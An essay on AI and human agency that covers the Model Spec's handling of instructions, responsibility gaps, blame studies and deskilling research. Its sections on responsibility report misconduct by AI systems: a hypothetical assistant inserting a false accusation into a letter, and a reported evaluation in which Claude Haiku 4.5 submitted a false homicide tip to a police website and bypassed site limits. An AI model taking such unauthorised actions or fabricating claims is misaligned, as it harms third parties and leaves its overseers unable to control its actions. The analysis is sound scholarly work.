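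No list of instructions covers every case, so developers also have to decide what a system should do when instructions run out. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI explains that more capable models need judgement in such cases. That month, it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

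The word "ordinarily" allows for cases in which following the instruction would defeat its purpose. Suppose the pay is above the minimum Ana told the assistant to accept, but during the night the assistant learns that the hospital is closing the ward and wants an answer by nine. Accepting would follow her instruction but probably not her wishes. But an assistant that departs from people's instructions to serve their wishes may also do so when it has misunderstood what they value. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but it can't guarantee that they will judge such cases well.

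The assistant could guess that Ana would no longer want the job and decline it. If it is right, the result fits her reasons, but she has had no chance to think about the closure. She might have wanted the job anyway, to move to another ward once she was there. Guessing makes more sense when she can easily undo the result. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, she may be happy to let it book restaurant tables, since she can cancel any booking it gets wrong. The same error rate would be alarming if it were resigning from jobs for her.

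If the assistant asks her instead, she learns the new fact and makes the choice herself, though she loses some sleep. Asking protects her control only if she has time to think about the question. If the assistant asked about everything, she would soon answer as carelessly as someone approving forty drafts in an hour, and she would have less control than if it had asked her once, about the closing ward. The wording matters too, because "The ward is closing, shall I decline?" suggests an answer. A better message would also mention that she could ask about other wards and say what will happen if she doesn't reply.

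If the offer expires at nine, refusing to act has the same effect as declining it, even though refusing can look like the cautious choice. A silent refusal could leave Ana worse off than a guess, because she wouldn't know there was anything left to do. If the assistant tells her that it has stopped and why, she can still act for herself. Refusing to help someone cheat on their taxes, by contrast, reduces that person's control over the result to protect other people, so it has to be justified by that protection and not by the user's autonomy.

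Sometimes the assistant can avoid all three by keeping the choice open, for example by asking the hospital for one more day, which commits Ana to very little. But if the hospital refused and Ana slept through its calls, the assistant would have to either accept a job on a ward that is closing or let the offer lapse. It would be guessing unless she had told it beforehand which mistake she would rather risk.

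## Taking responsibility for what an AI decided or did

Suppose the letter Ana's assistant sent explains why she wants to leave her present ward. It says that her colleague Tom keeps missing shifts, which is false. Tom has applied to the same hospital, which now drops him from its shortlist. Ana learns what the letter said about him when he phones her.

She can truthfully say she never meant to accuse Tom of anything, but he may still think she owes him something. Whether he is right depends on which of several things he means by calling her responsible.

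Many people helped cause what happened to him, including Ana, the assistant's developer and whoever at the hospital believed the letter, but fewer are answerable for it. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) describes people as answerable when others can intelligibly ask them to justify what they did. They have to explain what good they saw in acting as they did, so it isn't enough to report what happened, as an eyewitness would, or to describe a software fault. To be blameworthy, a person must also have been at fault, for instance through malice or carelessness. Taking responsibility is the act of accepting the duties that follow from a harm, such as explaining, apologising and putting things right.

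Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver shows that people can be expected to take responsibility for a harm they are not to blame for. Despite taking every reasonable care, the driver runs over and kills a child. Nobody should blame him for the death, but people would be appalled if he told the parents that it had nothing to do with him.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that when machines learn for themselves, the people who make and operate them may no longer be responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reports that Matthias saw a threat to "the moral framework of society", and that Sparrow thought such weapons would rule out morality and legality in war. The argument goes roughly like this:

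1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some AI systems cause harms that nobody who designs or uses them could control or foresee to that degree.
3. The systems are not morally responsible either.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for those harms.
5. But somebody ought to be.

The argument needs the last step because, as Kiener points out, a responsibility gap is more than an absence of responsibility. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but we don't think anything is missing.

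Some replies deny premise 2. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions, for example, are meant to help designers keep people in control, but they help only with systems that meet them. Porter (2021) describes a common-sense view that human beings are responsible for what autonomous systems do, and finds that the problem for this view is unforeseen harms. But whether someone could have foreseen a harm depends on how we describe it. Ana couldn't have predicted a lie about Tom's shifts, but she could have predicted that an assistant free to choose its own words would sometimes write something false about somebody. So premise 2 is much easier to defend for harms described in detail than for kinds of harm.

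Tigard denies premise 3. According to Gogoshin, Tigard thinks our ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to include machines. We could correct an assistant, and it could produce an apology. But it's hard to see what Tom would gain from the apology, since the assistant has no job or reputation to risk and can't make the hospital reconsider him unless somebody lets it.

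Others reject premise 5. Königs thinks responsibility gaps are no great cause for concern. Gogoshin accepts that they exist but thinks the practices they threaten, especially blame, often do harm. One of her examples, from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota, which used to fire workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers therefore hid small faults until they became large ones. Toyota later began to treat reports of mistakes as useful and to look for causes in the whole process, and the quality of its cars improved. Air traffic control had a similar success.

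John Danaher worries that the public expects the law to punish someone after a serious harm, and that people may lose trust in the law if there is nobody to punish. Königs replies that penalties meant to prevent future harm can satisfy this expectation.

The Toyota story is a good argument against relying on blame. But after Toyota stopped blaming its workers, it still needed them to say what had gone wrong and why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise distinguish several kinds of responsibility, including culpability and public accountability, and criticize the debate for conflating them. The gap argument is most convincing about culpability, because control and foresight matter most when we decide whether someone deserves blame. Even if nobody does, someone may still have to explain what happened.

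### Answering without fault

Kiener denies premise 1. On his account of "strict moral answerability", people are answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The lorry driver meets both conditions, since everyone who drives has an obligation to prevent accidents.

The word "strict" comes from law, where people can be strictly liable for an act whatever their state of mind, so a defendant gains nothing by proving that they took care. Someone who is strictly answerable, however, can escape blame by proving this, and the proof is part of the answer they owe. The driver might simply answer that he did his best, that it wasn't enough, and that he couldn't have prevented what happened.

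To defend the account, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that reasons still apply after we fail to act on them. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but couldn't, now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologizing. Similarly, the driver had every reason not to hit the child, and Kiener thinks the next best thing he can do is to face the parents, tell them what happened, and assure them that he took their child's safety seriously. If he refused, he would add disrespect to their loss. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes but admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

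David Shoemaker disagrees, holding that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. He thinks the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement, since the driver endorses no reason for hitting pedestrians and has nothing to change about how he drives. Shoemaker could still say that it would be decent of the driver to talk to the parents, so the disagreement is over whether they have a right to hear from him. It seems quite plausible that Tom has a right to hear from Ana, because she chose to have a machine write on her behalf, she stood to gain from the letter, and Tom had no say in any of it.

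When an AI system causes harm, Kiener expects many people to meet his conditions. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids off the road. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan each have to answer for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer, or mean that others should be asked first, but it doesn't remove the duty. An engineer whose faulty backup system never ran doesn't have to answer for the crash, because that system didn't help cause it.

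Kiener thinks AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. Engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers, executives and users may all have to answer for one accident. In practice nobody can question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

A defender of the gap argument might object that this changes the subject. Matthias and Sparrow wanted to know who deserves blame, and knowing that many people owe explanations doesn't settle that. Kiener replies by asking why we would also need blame if we had a fair way of making people answer. Questioning them may also show that somebody was at fault, who can then be blamed. This seems right, but the questioning may instead show that everyone took proper care. In that case nobody deserves blame, and the gap is no worse than the one left by any pure accident.

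But Kiener's reply assumes the answers will be informative. Tom wouldn't learn much if Ana, the developer and the hospital each told him truthfully that they had been careful and didn't know where the sentence came from.

### Volunteering

When so many people are answerable, it would help if one of them took responsibility. David Enoch has argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. In his view, the lorry driver isn't responsible immediately after the accident, but he can take responsibility and ought to. This duty covers only the "penumbra" of a person's agency, the things at its edges that aren't fully the person's own doing. A letter that goes out in Ana's name, at her request, with a sentence she never saw, fits that description well.

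Elinor Mason writes mainly about taking responsibility for acts that people don't fully control, such as those that come from hidden biases. She doesn't think anyone has a duty to do this, but people who value a good relationship have a reason to. If Ana answered every complaint from her colleagues by saying that the software did it, they could no longer rely on anything she sent them. They can trust her messages without knowing which ones she wrote if she takes responsibility for everything sent in her name.

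The argument from relationships is weaker when the people involved are strangers. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no relationship with its designer, and the designer may not want one. The duty to take responsibility that Enoch describes doesn't depend on what the designer wants, so it could cover such cases if the crash falls within the penumbra of the designer's agency.

Gogoshin also describes two proposals specific to AI. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a high-ranking officer could accept responsibility in advance for everything a military's autonomous devices do, even if the officer has no other causal link to those actions. Goetze argues that computer professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, though they aren't responsible for them to begin with.

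The main objection to taking responsibility for what an AI did is that nobody can create responsibility by announcing it. A passer-by who declares himself responsible for a collapsed bridge does not become responsible for it. Kiener, who has himself defended the power to take responsibility, now replies that the people he has in mind were answerable all along. By coming forward, they give everyone else permission to hold them to account, which removes the injustice of singling them out.

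That answers the objection for answerability. People also seem able to take on duties of repair at will, since they create duties this way whenever they make a promise. Ana could promise to write to the hospital and clear Tom's name even if she had played no part in the letter. But she can't make herself deserve blame by saying that she does. Waller, whom Gogoshin follows here, accepts that people can take charge of their lives and projects, but denies that this ever justifies blaming or punishing them.

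Taking responsibility doesn't give people control, though Daniel Dennett thinks that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain some control and have fewer accidents later. Gogoshin objects that blaming people for things they can't control often makes them feel helpless. She adds that people with the least money and security find it hardest to make amends, and may then be blamed more when they fail to.

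People who willingly take responsibility for an AI system can become scapegoats. The legal scholar Karen Yeung has warned that people who supervise automated systems may turn into "moral crumple zones". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, they take the blame for a system they only partly control, while its developers escape it. Blame is easier to shift in this way when someone volunteers to take it. Kiener relies on the volunteer's permission to remove the injustice of holding them responsible, but a junior nurse who "volunteers" because her manager expects it hasn't freely given that permission.

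The best protection is to keep asking the others to explain their part. On Kiener's own view, nobody becomes less answerable because someone else has taken responsibility, so Ana's apology to Tom shouldn't end the developer's duty to explain how its product generated a made-up accusation. It also matters who volunteers. Champagne and Tonkens's officer at least has enough rank to take the devices out of service, whereas the nurse can offer only her own punishment.

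### Responsible on paper

Institutions often assign responsibility without asking who is willing to take it. Suppose a hospital's rules make the ward manager responsible for hiring, but an AI system chooses the candidates and she signs the letters. She can't see why the system rejected someone, and she can't challenge the rejection. Elden argues that formal responsibility is empty when people can't access or contest the reasons a decision was actually based on.

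The manager could still give a rejected candidate good reasons. She might say that the ward needed someone with more experience, but she doesn't know whether experience affected the decision. In Davidson's terms, she can offer reasons that were available but can't say which one produced the decision. Even if she had found a better reason, she couldn't have acted on it, because nobody would have listened.

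Not knowing why a hiring system rejected an applicant may not excuse a manager who chose to rely on it. Like a drunk driver, she may have lost control through her own earlier choice. She may be unable to explain the rejection but able to explain why she handed hiring to a system whose decisions she couldn't question. If she says she didn't know why it rejected the applicant, she is also admitting that she relied on a system she didn't understand. If ignorance always excused people, anyone who wanted to avoid blame would have a reason to buy the most opaque system available.

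How far the excuse works should depend on how much choice she had. If the hospital imposed the system and would have dismissed her for ignoring it, Elden's argument largely excuses her, and the candidate should put the question to whoever imposed it. If she picked the system because it saved her time, she has to answer for that choice and for what she did to check the system. Ana's case falls in between, because she chose her assistant freely but had no realistic way to find out how it would describe her colleagues. It is fair to ask her why she let it send a letter she hadn't read, but she doesn't deserve the blame she would if she had written the sentence herself.

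### Whom people blame

Ordinary people don't seem to find a gap in such cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which a person and an AI both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each from 0 to 100 for how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without it.

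In the first study, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI to make money and that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts. They rated the AI higher than the user both for causing the losses (80 against 42) and for blame (78 against 45). The second and third studies varied who decided what, and the third also swapped the roles.

| What happened in the story | Average blame for the person | Average blame for the AI |
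|---|---|---|
| The person orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the means | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the person does it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the person chooses to hack | 94 | About 25 |

When a human and an AI were involved in a crime, one ordering it and the other carrying it out, people blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado think this is because AI seems less autonomous, so a person who gives it an order appears to control what it does, while a person who receives an order from it could refuse.

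However, the person's intention may explain the ratings as much as the AI's autonomy does. The person who ordered the hacking wanted a crime and the person who asked for money didn't, so the stories differ in intention as well as in how much the AI decided. When the AI chose the goal as well as the means, its autonomy increased further but the ratings barely changed. This result is easier to explain if participants were mainly looking for whoever meant to break the law.

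The last two studies added other parties to the story. In one, the AI's developer had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. In both versions, participants judged that the developer played a large part in causing the losses. Compared with participants whose story mentioned no developer, they rated the user lower, especially when the user had only asked for money, and rated the AI about the same. The other study split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money was 28, compared with 50 in the second study, though the two studies had different participants. Participants were not told to divide a fixed total among the parties.

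People do seem to treat blame as a roughly fixed amount to be divided, at least among human beings, which is the picture that Kiener rejects. The story contained more parts, but the user's actions had not changed. A company or user could exploit this to avoid blame by describing the system as a long chain of components.

These results only show how people react to one story about bank fraud, and even a widespread opinion about who is responsible could be wrong. They do suggest a practical risk that people will mostly blame the AI, which can't compensate anyone, and put less pressure on the people who can. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, giving a machine only a goal made it easier for people to cheat. Observers seem to judge people less harshly when they delegate this way, although the user in the bank fraud story had an innocent goal, unlike the cheats in those experiments.

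### Decisions about other people

Responsibility also matters when nothing has gone wrong. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that people who make decisions about others, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, owe them duties of consideration. These duties are partly practical and partly epistemic, concerning what decision-makers find out and believe. Using an automated system sometimes violates them, which Grant and colleagues regard as a weighty reason against opaque systems. Vaassen objected to such systems because they leave people unable to plan. A duty of consideration would protect even someone who had no plans to make, because it concerns how the decision-maker treats them.

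Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that for decisions like a prison sentence or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, something is missing even if the system is transparent and its decision is correct. Somebody should "bear the moral weight" of the decision, which means endorsing it as their own, for this particular person, aware of what it will do to that person's life. A judge who reads out a prison sentence that a system has calculated is only reporting the decision, not endorsing it in this way.

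Her argument rests on what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply because they are people. To receive it, she thinks, a defendant must be seen and taken seriously by someone who is also vulnerable and can appreciate what is at stake. AI systems can pursue goals, but in her view they can't take up a responsibility in this way. The relationship also matters, because judges and doctors already have duties to the people in front of them and would be handing those duties to something that has none. She thinks a system that judged all defendants by the same rules would treat them equally but still fail to give any of them this respect.

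Susienka also sees a loss for the decision-makers. Judges who have to pass a harsh sentence themselves keep facing the question of whether the law is right, but they can stop asking it if a system passes the sentence for them. Following John Dewey, she fears that citizens who hand over enough decisions will stop feeling responsible for their society at all.

One compromise is to let the system recommend and a person decide. Susienka doubts this would work, because people who can overrule a system are under pressure not to, and may end up in what Yeung calls crumple zones, where they are blamed for failures they had little control over. But she doesn't show that a judge with enough time and authority couldn't disagree with a recommendation and say so.

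The strongest reply to her is that a more accurate decision may show people more respect. If judges wrongly refused parole to ten of every hundred prisoners who should have it, and a system would wrongly refuse only five, insisting on human decisions would keep five more people in prison so that the others could have a judge who feels the weight of the case. Those five could reasonably say that taking them seriously would have meant getting the answer right. A judge's anguish would not help them, and a judge can feel it sincerely while being swayed by a prisoner's accent or skin colour.

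Susienka answers partly by pointing out that systems are often less fair than they look. COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict reoffending, more often wrongly marked black people as high risk and white people as low risk. But her main argument is meant to hold even for an accurate and unbiased system, so it can't depend on such unfairness. She also objects that statistical decisions treat people as members of a group, and says that probability gives us no information about any individual case. That is too strong, because a doctor who knows that nine in ten patients with a certain scan have a tumour knows something important about the next patient with that scan.

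The accuracy reply depends on there being a correct answer. A patient either has a tumour or doesn't, and most patients would rather have a correct diagnosis from a machine than a wrong one from a sympathetic doctor. They can still have a doctor tell them the result and help them decide what to do. In sentencing, a system might predict reoffending very well, but how many years a burglary deserves isn't something it can predict, and a defendant can reasonably want the people who impose the punishment to take responsibility for it. Susienka's argument is therefore convincing for sentencing but much weaker for diagnosis.

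She also accepts that some people might prefer a machine, for instance because human judges have treated people like them unfairly, and she wouldn't stop them. She would give people a right to a human decision, which they could choose not to use. This fits her argument, because if respect means taking a person seriously, it should include taking seriously their view of who ought to decide.

### A false tip about a murder

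On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the form indicated that the sender might have information about one of the killings, but the model had none. Anthropic had instructed it to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

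The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic called them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the call to 7 October. Two days later, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

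Nobody intended to send the police a false tip. If we asked the people who ran the test Anscombe's question "Why?" about the tip, they could reject it by saying that they didn't know they were sending it. But they can't reject the same question about having a model perform tasks on live websites picked at random, because they did that on purpose and presumably had reasons, such as wanting realistic practice or test material.

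Their answer to the second question largely settles whether there is a responsibility gap here. Nobody could have foreseen a tip about this murder on this site, but a random selection of webpages will include some where a false entry could hurt people, and many tasks on webpages end with submitting a form. Someone who throws stones over a wall without looking can't foresee whom they will hit, but that doesn't excuse them. Premise 2 of the gap argument therefore looks false in this case, unless the team had safeguards it had good reason to trust, and they failed in an unforeseeable way. Anthropic's staff may have had such safeguards. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on such facts, which the company is best placed to know.

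It's easier to say who should answer. Anthropic ran the test, and anyone who lets a model act on real websites is obliged to guard against this sort of thing. Strictly, Kiener's conditions apply only to harm, and the tip did very little, since the website discarded it. Still, the police department had to search its records, and it reminded companies in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Because the harm was small, a short answer would be enough. The department could reasonably expect Anthropic to explain what had happened, why the test reached the department's website, and what would stop it happening again.

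Anthropic gave at least part of that answer. It notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House on the cases that concerned government bodies, and said that it was changing how it trains its models. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations. A company can take responsibility like this without making a scapegoat of a junior engineer. But it can also use its size to keep the person who chose the random webpages from ever having to explain the choice, and an outsider can't easily tell which has happened.

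Anthropic may owe more than stopping the tests. Wong and Rieder (2025) argue in *When Algorithms Fail* that shutting down a harmful system or reversing its decisions is often not enough, because the harm can have lasting effects that call for moral repair. If a detective had spent a week on the tip, or told the victim's family about it, Anthropic would have owed the detective or the family much more than a change of policy. As it was, the family may never have heard of the tip.

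For nearly twelve weeks the police couldn't have asked anyone for an explanation, because they didn't know there was anything to explain. Tom at least knew he had lost his place on the shortlist. If the hospital hadn't told him why, he would have had no reason to phone Ana. Even if she had been willing to answer for the letter, no one might ever have asked her to.

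## Whether long use of AI weakens or extends the capacity to act for reasons

So far Ana has made one decision with her assistant. If she makes hundreds more with it over the next ten years, her ability to make such decisions on her own may change. A person who hands over a decision today can make the next one alone only if they still have that ability.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and no longer trusting it

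A nurse who uses software for ten years to work out how fast a drip should run may forget how to do it herself. A student nurse who trains with the same software may never learn. Another nurse may still be able to do the calculation but no longer trust her own answers, so she accepts the software's figure even when she has correctly worked out that it is wrong.

Deskilling covers the first two cases, in which someone loses a skill or fails to acquire it because a system does the work instead. Buijsman and colleagues extend the term to the third case. They distinguish cognitive deskilling, which affects what people can do, from metacognitive deskilling, which lowers their confidence in what they do without AI. They cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI, and a study in which auditors who had mostly worked with audit-support software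 did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues.

Ana needs practice, the student needs teaching, and the third nurse needs to find out how often she is right. The same person can also have different needs in different areas. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives the example of a professional programmer who is a beginner with an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Data on how skilled workers use AI are therefore weak evidence of what it does to people who are still learning.

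### Losing autonomy in one area and gaining it overall

Buijsman and colleagues define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill. They argue that it can fall in one area while a person's overall autonomy rises. A programmer who relies on a coding assistant may gradually lose some ability to write code alone but be able to build more with the assistant than they could before, which gives them less control over the means but more over the end. They think this may be no problem, but that losing autonomy in making decisions, or control over one's own values, is much more serious.

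They also explain why few people regret what calculators did to mental arithmetic. Calculators are far more reliable than AI systems, and their serious failures are easier to spot. This suggests the trade becomes a loss when people give up the skill needed to tell whether the system is serving their ends. A programmer who can no longer read code may not notice that a program does something other than what they wanted. It can also be a loss if someone else controls access to the system, since a programmer who can't work without it has to accept whatever its owner charges.

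### Doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The centres then used the system on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare how well doctors performed unaided before and after its introduction.

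In about the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The comparison has weaknesses. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the fall remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex. But Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season may have made a difference.

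Doctors using the AI found growths in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below their earlier rate of 28.4% without it. The difference might be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors' skill fell by more than the AI could make up for, or something else changed, such as the patients or the workload.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, they would be looking less carefully, which is easier to reverse than forgetting what an adenoma looks like.

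A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

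| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before, so the AI seems to have helped the inexperienced doctors without teaching or deskilling them.

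The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary, though neither study shows what happens after ten years. In the Norwegian trial, three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a decline in spotting the smallest polyps because it excluded those under 5 mm.

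### Learning with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised new mathematics. Students whose AI tool would solve the problems for them did better in practice than students without AI, but worse in a later test that everyone took unaided. A third group, who had an AI tutor designed to question them and fill gaps in their knowledge without giving them the answers, did no worse in the test than students without AI.

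*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a study at Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library they had not used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without it. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, those who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. On average, the group with the assistant was not significantly faster at the tasks.

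The quiz tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand how the library works, which are the skills needed to check AI-written code. So handing coding over to an AI may be less harmless than it first seemed, at least for people who haven't yet learned to code.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. In three, people mostly relied on the assistant, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and averages ranged from 65% to 86%. But only 26 people had the assistant, so each group was tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

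Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments in which people worked through a series of problems in about 15 minutes. Some could use an AI assistant that had the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems.

| Problems | People analysed | Solved without AI: had AI earlier / never had it | Skipped: had AI earlier / never had it |
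|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by using the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

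The people with AI had missed some practice and may also have been less willing to try, but they would not have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to instant answers, working alone feels harder than before, and that people who don't work alone never find out what they are capable of.

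Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, so they lost nothing by skipping a problem. They might have tried harder at something that mattered to them. Still, persistence is part of the self-control that the competency condition requires, and people often have to think hard without being paid for it.

These experiments tested people straight after they had used AI, so they can't show whether the effects last. A few studies ran longer, including one described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), in which people checked claims with AI over several weeks. They were more accurate while they had the AI, but their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it fell from week to week. The paper also cites an experiment that found neither loss of skill nor learning after AI assistance.

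*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 393 people, a language model's effect on critical thinking depended on when people had access to it and how much time they had for the task.

People may not become less intelligent even if particular skills suffer. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, such as arithmetic, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory. Training programmes have mostly failed to improve these abilities broadly, which suggests that handing tasks to AI may not harm them much. But schooling does seem to change them modestly, so they leave open how AI might affect these abilities in young children or over decades.

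### What people say about themselves

Surveys are less useful for measuring ability. *PAUSE* (2026) describes two studies. In Gerlich's study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on measures of critical thinking. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Either pattern could arise because people who dislike hard thinking are quicker to use AI. The workers may also have been right to think less about tasks that AI does well.

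People also report that AI extends what they can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work they couldn't have done before. We can't tell from this how much they could now do without AI. A developer might truthfully report building something new with AI and still fail Shen and Tamkin's quiz about how it works.

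### Devices that enable moral agency

Most of these experiments measure what people can do after they lose access to the AI, which may be the wrong test for people who will always have it.

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025) that AI can give people capacities they would otherwise lack, including some they need to be morally responsible. They discuss AI-extenders, which do part of their users' thinking. Unlike a delivery robot, an AI-extender isn't autonomous by itself, but the system it forms with its user is. One example is a navigation app that a taxi driver always has on and follows without question.

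On their account, a moral agent must be able to make free choices, deliberate about what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and act on that deliberation, with the motivation to do so. For each condition, they imagine one user whose device helps them meet it and another whose device prevents this.

| Condition | Device enables agency | Device undermines agency |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Mari has a severe personality disorder, and a smart shirt helps her control her impulses | Reko's planning app gradually takes over his daily choices |
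| Moral deliberation | Riku can't read other people's emotions, and a smart helmet detects them for him | Jari's memory enhancer gives him vivid memories of things that never happened |
| Motivation and ability to act | Lisa is too depressed to do what she has decided to do, and a pump gives her chemicals that raise her motivation | Sari lets a "moral enhancer" make hard decisions, and stops feeling that the motives are hers |

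These devices are hypothetical, but similar ones exist. Researchers have built a wristband and heart-rate belt that detect when a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is close to an outburst and suggest ways to calm down.

Depending on a device doesn't always make people less autonomous, and Riku's case is a good example. He wants to respond to other people's feelings but doesn't notice when he has upset someone. The helmet lets him notice, so he can be considerate for reasons of his own. He can also now be cruel, because he can see that a friend is hurt and carry on anyway. The helmet therefore gives him a capacity to respond to reasons, whether or not he behaves better.

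Lisa's case is less clear, and Telakivi and colleagues admit that motivation is harder to supply. If the pump starts only after she has decided what to do, it helps her carry out her own decision, as a cup of coffee might. If it made her equally eager to do anything at all, it would be closer to the flattery that could push Ana towards any job.

### Whether only helpful devices belong to the person

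It seems natural to treat Mari and her shirt together as a moral agent, but to treat Reko as a moral agent whose app is getting in his way. Since both cases involve a person and a device, Telakivi and colleagues ask whether we have any good reason to count the shirt as part of the agent but not the app.

They answer that what makes up a thinking process and what makes up an agent are separate questions. A moral agent is whatever has the three capacities, so to find out what belongs to the agent, we should look for whatever provides them. Mari's shirt helps provide one of these capacities, whereas Reko's app suppresses one he already had.

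Whether a device counts as part of a person depends on how it affects her capacities, not on whether the results are good, so people can't take credit for its successes and then blame it for their mistakes. If Mari calmly decides to humiliate someone while wearing the shirt, she deserves the blame, because the shirt has made her able to choose. People already make a similar distinction about their own mental states. The craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict is in his own brain, but it moves him as if it came from outside.

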